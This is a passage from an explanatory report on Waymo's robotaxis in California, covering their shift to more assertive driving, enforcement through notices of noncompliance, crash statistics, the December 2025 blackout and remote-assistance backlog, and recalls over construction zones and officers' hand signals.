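Ludwick said that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, and that Waymo needed more assertive ones to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the county's transportation authority had already asked the state in January 2023 not to let Waymo offer a commercial service throughout the city. Its letter described emergency calls about AVs blocking traffic, sometimes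 for hours. Stopping because of stuck software is a different problem from yielding too often, but both delay the traffic behind.

Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown. She had once sat in one for several minutes behind a double-parked car while somebody unloaded furniture. She now thinks Waymos get around as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars.

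These delays add up as the fleet grows. A Waymo waiting behind a double-parked car makes the obstacle longer, and a second Waymo behind the first makes it longer still. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* that Waymo has about 4,000 cars and plans to have 20,000 within 14 months.

Bindley compared the cars to a nice guy tired of people taking advantage of him, but Ludwick's published comments don't mention exploitation. Comparing recordings from before and after the change could still help explain the short cut-in gaps discussed earlier, though nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

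### Crossing the double yellow line

Ludwick's other reason was that traffic rules can conflict. His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane on a road with a double yellow line. Drivers aren't supposed to cross the line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic. He said a human would go around the truck, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

This is the kind of exception that a flexible policy on traffic law would allow, like passing the broken-down lorry in the previous section. But the software first has to work out that the truck is making a delivery and not queuing for a red light. The AV also needs a long stretch of empty road. Suppose it drives 30 metres in the opposite lane at 5 metres per second. That takes six seconds, in which an oncoming car at 40 km/h covers 67 metres, so the AV needs to see almost 100 metres of clear road before it pulls out.

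On a busy street, the car may never get a clear oncoming lane. It then has to edge out and see whether an oncoming driver makes room, so how assertive it is matters as much as whether it may cross the line. The oncoming driver has right of way and did nothing to cause the blockage. If the car pushes in to avoid obstructing traffic on its own side, it may obstruct oncoming traffic instead.

Waymo doesn't seem to have published the conditions under which its cars cross the line. Tesla's conditions for rolling stops became public only because of a recall.

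### What people saw and what Waymo confirmed

Ludwick confirmed the general change and the truck manoeuvre, but would not comment on particular incidents of rule-breaking. Most of the other evidence for a new driving style comes from people who happened to be nearby.

| Reported behaviour | Who reported it | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|
| Two Waymos changed lanes at the same moment in a tunnel | A driver behind them | None given |
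| A Waymo crossed a four-way stop alongside another car instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling | Bindley, who names no witness | None given |
| A Waymo accelerated as soon as a pedestrian had passed its front | The pedestrian | None given |
| A Waymo slowed at a junction but didn't stop | A resident who heard it from a friend | It designs its cars to stop fully |
| A Waymo made an illegal U-turn | Two police officers | It was looking into the incident |

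The Waymo that crossed the four-way stop alongside another car was doing what Nissan's researchers called piggybacking. Human drivers accept this when it delays nobody, but Bindley doesn't say whether anyone else had to wait, so it could have been either good local manners or queue-jumping. Changing lanes without a signal is harder to defend, because it makes the car harder for other drivers to predict and gives it no advantage.

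The story of the rolling stop is the weakest, since it came second-hand from a friend and conflicts with Waymo's statement. But a car designed to stop fully may still sometimes fail to. Waymo's logs would show whether the car's speed reached zero.

Later coverage made the change sound more drastic. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, says the Journal observed Waymos running red lights, but Bindley's article doesn't mention this. He also blames the new style for one Waymo hitting a dog and another driving into a police standoff, but gives no evidence that either car would have behaved differently with the old software. People who have just read that Waymos are aggressive are also more likely to notice and film one doing something odd.

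### The San Bruno U-turn

The best-documented incident happened early one Saturday in September 2025 in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for drunk drivers and, he told Bindley, had just been discussing how Waymos were starting to drive more like humans. A Waymo on the other side of the junction then made a U-turn. The officers saw a sign forbidding it and switched on their lights, and the car pulled over. When the partner walked up to the driver's side, the window rolled down and a Waymo employee apologised through a speaker.

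The officers didn't write a ticket. The department joked online that its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'", according to Newsday, and called the turn a glitch. Human drivers make illegal U-turns to save time, but this one may well have been a glitch, because software that missed the sign, or relied on a map without it, would have made the same turn. The incident doesn't show that Waymo had decided its cars could break the rule.

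### Notices instead of tickets

Police in California couldn't ticket the car because officials interpreted state law as allowing traffic tickets only for an actual driver. Lawmakers had passed a bill in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, to deal with this. Since July 1, 2026, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) and the Assembly's paper describe the procedure:

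1. An officer sees an AV apparently break a traffic law and may tell the company's remote operator that a notice will follow.
2. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration and insurance papers, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. If there was no traffic stop, the notice goes to the company's address.
3. The company must send the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours. If the officer thinks the car's driving put somebody at risk, they can ask for a priority review, which cuts this to 24 hours.
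4. The DMV may ask for video of the incident and data on the car's speed, braking and steering.

A company that fails to pass on a notice to the DMV can lose its permit, but the rules set no penalty for the traffic violation itself. A human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence. Police don't have to send the DMV a copy of the notice, so California State Assembly staff couldn't see how the department would learn of one that a company didn't report.

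Jalopnik's *Police Can't Ticket Driverless Waymo For Illegal U-Turn* reports that the original bill would have let police ticket driverless cars, but lawmakers weakened it late in the process. Headlines such as KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* therefore overstate the law. California can impose fines, however. Moon's (2026) *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* describes a new penalty for blockages that last more than 30 minutes.

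The notices could still lead the DMV to use its other powers. The department can now limit a company's fleet size, speed or operating area for public safety, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Previously, its only formal options were to suspend or revoke a permit. The DMV has since barred Waymo from the state's freeways, though because of issues with construction zones rather than minor traffic violations.

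There seems to be no public count of the notices issued so far, nor any news report of a notice being issued. In November 2026, a video showed a Waymo speeding past traffic on a San Francisco freeway and apparently trying to pass highway patrol cars that were holding the traffic back. Maxwell explains the notices in her article about the incident but doesn't say that anyone issued one.

Parking is the only kind of violation with a proper count, because the city issues ordinary tickets for it. Electrek's *Waymo racked up 8,300+ SF parking tickets and nearly $1M in fines* (2026) reports 589 tickets in San Francisco in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The weekly average rose from about 80 in 2025 to about 145 in 2026. The fleet grew quickly, so these totals don't show whether each car parked worse. Most of the increase since 2024 also came before the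 Journal's report. The most common violation was using spaces intended for vehicles such as tour buses. It accounted for about a quarter of the tickets since the start of 2025 and has little to do with how assertively a car drives.

So California fines Waymo about $115 on average when a car parks illegally and nothing when the same car makes an illegal turn.

### Crashes before and after

Waymo regularly compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same cities. In September 2026, it reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, over all its driverless miles up to the end of June. It also reported 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 86% fewer involving cyclists. The company estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies that it had about 185.

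An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also found a large benefit. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares only crashes from 2021 to 2024 that a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

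Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was less data, it was 4% higher. Ludwick's argument that passive cars didn't suit San Francisco fits these figures, but so do other explanations, such as the city's steep, crowded streets. The study can't show whether the new style is safe, because its data end before anybody reported the change.

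Waymo's totals combine its earlier and more assertive driving, but we can partly separate them by comparing two of its updates. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* gives the company's estimate up to the end of 2025, when it had driven about 170 million miles. Like the earlier estimate, it was 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. If both figures are correct to the nearest percentage point and the human crash rate used for comparison stayed the same, the reduction over the 100 million miles between the updates must have been about 80% to 84%. These figures don't suggest that assertive driving made injury crashes much more common.

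A smaller increase might not show up in these totals, though. At Waymo's average rate, 100 million miles produce about 70 injury crashes, so the counts for two such periods could differ by a third by chance. The first total also includes the last months of 2025, when the cars were already more assertive. Since then, Waymo has expanded into new areas, where crashes may be more or less common regardless of how assertively its cars drive.

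Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major software update, so that a good record under old software can't hide problems with the new version. He also points out in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their miles in California, so fewer people are in the cars to get hurt. An injury comparison may therefore make the driving look somewhat safer than it is.

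Fatal crashes are too rare to show whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Zipper reports that the cars had been involved in two fatal crashes after 127 million miles, though Waymo was not directly responsible for either. American drivers average about one death per 80 million miles, or about 1.6 over the same distance, and chance could easily explain a difference that small.

### Hit from behind

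Understanding AI reviewed the 78 crashes between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026 involving a driverless Waymo in which somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. We would expect rear-end crashes like these if caution were making Waymo's cars hard to predict.

| What the Waymo was doing | Rear-end crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
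| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Dropping off or picking up a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of stopped cars | 1 |

Half of the drivers hit a Waymo that was waiting at a sign or light, where they should have expected it to stop. A Waymo has to stop at a red light, but a full stop at a stop sign might surprise a driver who expected it to roll through, as many people do. The review doesn't separate crashes at signs from those at lights. Crashes with moving or yielding cars are more likely to involve unexpected braking, and the review found two possible examples of phantom braking, in which a car brakes for no real hazard. In one, the Waymo had stopped for an emergency vehicle that may not have existed.

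The proportion of rear-end crashes is also hard to interpret without the crash rate. In earlier figures cited by Liu, conventional cars were hit from behind in 14% of their crashes, compared with 62% in the Waymo review. If human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, they are hit from behind in 14 of them. With 82% fewer crashes, Waymo's cars have 18 over the same distance and are hit from behind in about 11. By this estimate, Waymo's cars are hit from behind slightly less often than human-driven ones, and the proportion is high because they have so few other crashes. The estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different places and kinds of crash, but it shows that a high proportion of rear-end crashes doesn't prove that AVs brake in surprising ways.

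After several rear-end crashes, NHTSA investigated Waymo's former rival Cruise over inappropriate hard braking. The agency closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

To find out whether Waymo's caution surprises people, researchers would need to know how often other drivers hit its cars per thousand stops of each kind, and how often they hit human-driven cars on the same streets. For pick-ups, taxis would be the fairest comparison. Researchers would also need the rates for each software version. If timid braking was causing crashes, the rate for moving and yielding cars should have fallen as the cars became more assertive, while the rate at red lights stayed about the same.

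Waymo could do much of this from its own records, but outsiders can't. California's new rules require companies to report hard braking only for cars on testing permits, and only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. That leaves out Waymo's commercial service and many of the city streets where its cars meet other drivers.

### Too cautious to be safe?

Understanding AI concludes that when Waymo's cars contributed to a serious crash, they had almost always been too cautious. The most dramatic case was in October 2025, when a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't ready for freeways onto US 101. It stopped in the right-hand lane, just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. When it had been stopped for more than two minutes, an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck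 complained of back pain.

This crash supports Ludwick's point that a passive car can be dangerous, but being more assertive towards other drivers wouldn't have prevented it, because the Waymo stopped after reaching the limits of where it could drive. Another Waymo, in Palo Alto, stopped in a crosswalk for a cyclist who was crossing against a red light, and the cyclist rode into its side. Continuing to drive might have avoided that collision.

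The review's descriptions also come largely from Waymo's own crash reports, and it includes only crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag. A car that startles a pedestrian or takes somebody else's turn usually causes neither. If assertive driving leads mainly to near misses, a review of serious crashes will show problems caused by too much caution but few caused by assertiveness.

### The school-bus recall

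In December 2025, the month of the Journal's report, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, suggested that a flawed software update might be responsible. When Zipper asked Waymo about this, Trent Victor, its director of safety research, didn't address it directly but said that every major update undergoes rigorous testing, on real roads and in simulation.

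The timing seems to be the only public evidence linking the recall to the new style. A change that made the cars more likely to go around a stopped truck could also have made them more likely to go around a stopped bus. But even if Cummings is right about an update, it may have had nothing to do with assertiveness.

### Who decides what the rules allow?

Some of the people Bindley interviewed were uneasy about the company's judgement as well as its cars' driving. One resident, Cossette Drossler, admitted she rolls through stop signs herself when it is safe, and didn't want to sit behind a Waymo making a full stop on an empty street. But she didn't entirely trust the car to judge the risk.

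People have reasons beyond hypocrisy to object when Waymo's cars break rules that human drivers also break. A police officer can ticket a human driver for crossing a double yellow line, and the driver can contest the ticket in court. Waymo decides in advance when thousands of cars may cross the line, doesn't publish that decision, and stands to gain from quicker trips. If its interpretation is wrong, every car will repeat the mistake, while California's notices let officers object to only one manoeuvre at a time and carry no set penalty.

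Waymo responds that it designs its software to respect the rules of the road, but that the rules sometimes conflict and require common sense. After the San Bruno stop, a spokesperson added that California regulators already oversee its cars closely, according to ArcaMax. The point about conflicting rules is a good answer for the delivery truck, since the software has to either wait or cross the line, and either may break a rule. It doesn't cover an illegal U-turn or an unsignalled lane change, where no rules seem to conflict.

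Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Understanding AI that we could judge a Waymo stopped in a no-stopping zone by whether the stop was lawful or by whether a taxi would have stopped there. A company that wants its cars to fit in will be drawn to the second test, but taxi drivers differ, so it still has to decide whose common sense its cars should follow.

Waymo could address much of this by giving the DMV a list of the rules its cars may deliberately break, with the conditions for each, before it releases the software. The department could then reject an exception before thousands of cars began to use it. Officers would also know whether a car broke a rule by mistake or by design.

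## Dark traffic lights and police directing traffic

The usual rules at a junction stop applying when the traffic lights fail or a police officer takes over. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Officers had to direct traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency department advised residents to stay at home. After reports that Waymo's robotaxis had stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of junctions, the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the company's passenger service, asked what had gone wrong.

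### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo (2026) replied in a January 30 filing that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases, the software also requests confirmation from remote assistance (off-site staff who answer an AV's queries but don't steer it) that going through the junction is safe and appropriate. The car waits until someone answers.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars. The checks had worked well enough in smaller power cuts.

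| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 pm | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cross the junctions without notable problems |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and staff take longer to answer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends rides and tells its cars to park or return to their depots |
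| Next day | Rides resume, except in areas that still have no power |

The filing doesn't explain why the requests surged five hours after the first lights failed. In late December, the sun sets in San Francisco just before 5 pm, so darkness may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge, but this is a guess.

829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. According to the blog post, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The filing reports 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The commission's definition covers only stops in which the car can't proceed without outside help, but Waymo argues that nobody can be sure whether help was necessary without reviewing each stop.

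Some of these cars stopped in heavy traffic or behind another stationary vehicle rather than at a dark signal. The rate of stops at dark signals must therefore have been lower than one for about every 4.4 crossings, but Waymo hasn't published it.

In more than 96% of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody had to fetch the car in the remaining stops, which numbered fewer than 64, and some of those cars had already parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

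The commission had also asked how long the stoppages lasted and whether the cars were carrying passengers. Waymo described its general advice to passengers but gave no durations or passenger numbers. A car that stopped for two minutes would therefore count the same as one that blocked a lane for forty. The company had at first claimed that even the number of stops was confidential.

### Remote assistance as a bottleneck

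A backlog can build up if cars request help faster than staff can respond. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose all 829 cars are driving in the area at once, each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, and the software requests help at one signal in ten. Staff then receive about 16.6 requests a minute (829/5 × 1/10). If they can answer 15 a minute, the queue grows by about 1.6 cars every minute.

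After 19 minutes, 30 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait two minutes, long enough to count as a stoppage under the commission's definition. After 55 minutes, the time Waymo took to suspend its service once requests surged, 87 cars are waiting, and the next will wait almost six minutes.

| Assumption changed | Requests per minute | Useful answers per minute | Cars waiting after 55 minutes |
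|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.6 | 15 | 87 |
| Staff answer 10% more requests | 16.6 | 16.5 | 4 |
| The software asks at one signal in 20 | 8.3 | 15 | 0 |
| One answer in five achieves nothing | 16.6 | 12 | 252 |

The table slightly exaggerates the problem because a waiting car doesn't reach any more signals. Under the original assumptions, once 79 cars were waiting, the other 750 would send only 15 requests a minute, so the queue would stop growing. The real request rate was probably also much lower, since at the invented rate the cars would have crossed 7,000 dark signals in 42 minutes. Waymo hasn't published how many requests it received or how many people were answering them, but a smaller team would fall behind in the same way with fewer requests.

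Staff's answers can be useless if they deal with the cars in the wrong order. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the blackout were blocking others. If staff clear the second car in a line before the first, it still can't move, and by the time it can, the answer may be out of date. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suggests that handling requests poorly can create "spiraling delays" worse than a staff shortage alone would cause. He was speculating, and he also considered whether the power cut had disabled wireless communications or whether the cars had rejected the staff's suggestions. Waymo's later account supports the idea of a backlog but doesn't mention the order in which staff answered.

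Even a quick answer may come too late at a four-way stop. In the earlier example of two cars starting together, the AV had to move within a second of the other car's stop to be sure of keeping its turn. A remote worker who needs ten seconds to look at the camera images and reply can confirm that the light is dark but can't settle whose turn it is, because by then other drivers may have decided that the Waymo is letting everyone through.

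Smith also questions whether a car that waits like this should count as fully self-driving. The engineering organisation SAE's standard classification distinguishes level 3 systems, which may need a human to take over, from level 4 systems, which must be able to reach a safe enough state by themselves. He suggests that level 3 may be the better label for a car that just pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't.

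### Fewer questions

Waymo's systems now alert staff when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so staff can respond sooner. The company can also now mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests.

Knowing about the power cut helps because a light that looks dark may be working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one light in 1,000 is dark on an ordinary day, and that the software mistakes a working light for a dark one once in 10,000 approaches. A light that looks dark then has about a 9% chance of working, and may be red, so it makes sense to ask a person. If 90% of the lights in an area are dark, the chance falls to about 1 in 90,000, and asking at every junction would achieve very little.

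Someone has to update the marked area as power returns, and the cars still have to detect lights that come back on. They also need a way to take turns with human drivers, since the outage information determines only which rule applies. There seems to be no published evidence yet of how the changes performed in another outage of this size.

Suspending the service does not take the cars off the road immediately, because they still have to reach a parking place or depot and may pass through more dark junctions on the way. Smith and his colleague Matt Wansley had already called for emergency plans that cover overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and AVs blocking roads. Smith wants local officials involved because they often know the problems well but have little power over the companies.

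### When an officer disappears from view

When an officer is directing traffic at a junction with a dark signal, drivers have to go when the officer tells them to, even if somebody else arrived first. The usual practice of treating a dark signal as a four-way stop doesn't apply.

In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 cars that might not stay stopped after stopping for an officer's hand signal, and could enter the junction without permission. The recall covers cars with software older than the September 17 release, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), which cites NHTSA's recall notice.

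The recall followed a collision. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

So the software seems to have recognised the officer and interpreted the signal correctly, but failed to keep following it. A 12-metre lorry crossing at 20 km/h can hide an officer for about two seconds. A human driver assumes the officer is still there and the instruction still applies. Software that determined priority only from what its sensors currently detected might instead treat the junction as a four-way stop at which it was next to go.

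Storing the instruction forever would cause a different problem, because officers leave and traffic lights start working again. A car that has lost sight of the officer could stay stopped until it detects a new signal or other evidence that suggests nobody is directing traffic any more, such as nearby drivers taking turns. If the evidence is unclear, the software can send the question to remote staff, provided they aren't already busy with a blackout.

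### The traffic break

The California Highway Patrol also controls traffic with its cars. In a traffic break, officers switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway to hold drivers back, often so that crews can remove debris or deal with an accident. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he had never heard of traffic breaks when he moved to California. The first one he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car.

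The Waymo mentioned in the previous section tried to pass highway patrol cars during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in November. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer swerves into the gap, and the Waymo eventually falls back into line. The Highway Patrol said that several officers had moved their cars to block the Waymo, and that the agency had not been in contact with the company before or after the incident.

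Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, adds that the Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter dates the incident to Friday, November 6, but Rivers places it a day after three Waymos entered a construction zone, which would make it November 10.

The video can't show how the software interpreted the patrol cars. If it classified them as slow vehicles, trying to get around them was ordinary overtaking, like passing a double-parked delivery truck. To recognise a traffic break, the software has to notice that the patrol cars are weaving with their lights on and that other drivers are staying behind them. No single movement means "don't pass", but even a person who has never seen a traffic break can usually work out that they shouldn't.

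Under California rules announced in April 2026, officials can electronically ask a company to direct its AVs to leave or avoid an emergency area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Automotive Fleet reports that cars already inside must leave and that a company may lose its permit if they don't.

This could work well for a fire that closes a street for several hours. It is less suitable for a traffic break, because a car travelling at 65 mph covers about 3.5 km in two minutes. Unless officials send the order in advance, cars already on that stretch will reach the patrol cars before the two minutes are up. Two minutes is also too long for an officer directing traffic at a busy junction to wait.

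### California's freeway restriction

In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the traffic break had contributed to the November 11 freeway ban. The main reason, however, was that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones.

The construction-zone problem had started months earlier. The Washington Times (2026) reports six incidents in the Phoenix area in April and seven Waymos driving between lane-closure cones in the Bay Area on May 18. Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May and recalled 3,871 cars in June. It began using freeways again in late July (Holt, 2026).

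NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible reasons a car might enter a construction zone at speed. The software might fail to recognise the zone, or it might be "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". The second reason suggests that better detection alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a car could detect the cones and still steer past them if its software prioritised avoiding another hazard.

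The incidents started again in the autumn. The recall documents that Rivers cites list eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these cases. Outside California, its freeway pause affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

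Waymo filed separate recalls for the closed lanes and for officers' hand signals on the same day. As of November 30, it had no final fix for the closed lanes, so it was keeping the cars off freeways. California's restriction will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem. Paoletto reports that Waymo must show, among other things, that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely, and that it plans to continue testing on highways with a specialist in the car.

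Waymo has completed its update for officers' hand signals, but that doesn't prove the update works. Its cars entered construction zones again after earlier corrective measures. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is also investigating whether an update meant to stop Waymos from passing school buses failed, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

### Whose gestures to obey

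An AV also has to determine whether the person signaling to it has the authority to direct it. Hogan asks what should happen if someone other than a police officer waves a robotaxi through a red light. Anyone can misdirect a car that obeys every wave, but too much caution about gestures will keep it from moving when the police need it to.

Whether an autonomous vehicle obeys a person directing traffic should depend on the gesture, as a simple calculation shows. Let q be the probability that the person has authority, I the harm from obeying an impostor and O the harm from ignoring an officer. The expected harm is (1 − q)I from obeying and qO from ignoring the gesture, so obeying is better when q is above I/(I + O). The harm values below are invented.

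| What the gesture asks for | Cost of obeying an impostor | Cost of ignoring an officer | Obey if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Go through a red light without checking for traffic | 100 | 5 | 95% |
| Go through a red light after checking that other traffic has stopped | 5 | 5 | 50% |

On these numbers, an AV should stop for almost anyone who signals it to stop. It needs much better evidence that the person is an officer before following their wave through a red light, but it needs less if it treats the wave as permission and still checks that the way is clear. It should check even when it is certain that the officer is genuine, because the officer may not have noticed a cyclist.

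Stopping for everyone lets people exploit the AV. A prankster, or someone who wants to threaten the passenger, can hold it in place by raising a hand. The AV can reduce this risk by stopping first and then looking for reasons to stay stopped, such as a uniform or a police car with its lights on. It can also watch other drivers. If they are stopping for the same person, the signal is more likely to be genuine, and ignoring it is more dangerous.

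In a blackout, a bystander with no official authority might step into the road and start directing traffic, and drivers may follow the bystander's signals because everyone else is doing so. An AV that insisted on going in order of arrival at a dark junction could then drive into somebody whom the bystander had just waved through. It makes more sense for the AV to cooperate with the bystander there, but to refuse an invitation to run a working red light.

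A driver doesn't need any authority to wave an AV ahead at a four-way stop, because they are only giving up their own turn. The software has to predict whether that driver will wait, and the car must be able to stop if they don't. But the driver can't give up anyone else's turn, so the AV can't use the wave to predict what a pedestrian or a car coming from another direction will do.

Remote staff could help with difficult cases, since a person may recognise a uniform or an improvised hand signal that the software can't. But a large power cut puts officers at many junctions at once, just when remote staff have the most requests to answer. The AV therefore needs a safe default for when nobody replies. If an officer has told it to stop, it can stay where it is. If somebody is waving it on and the software still isn't sure, the car should pull over as soon as it safely can so that it doesn't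 block the lane.
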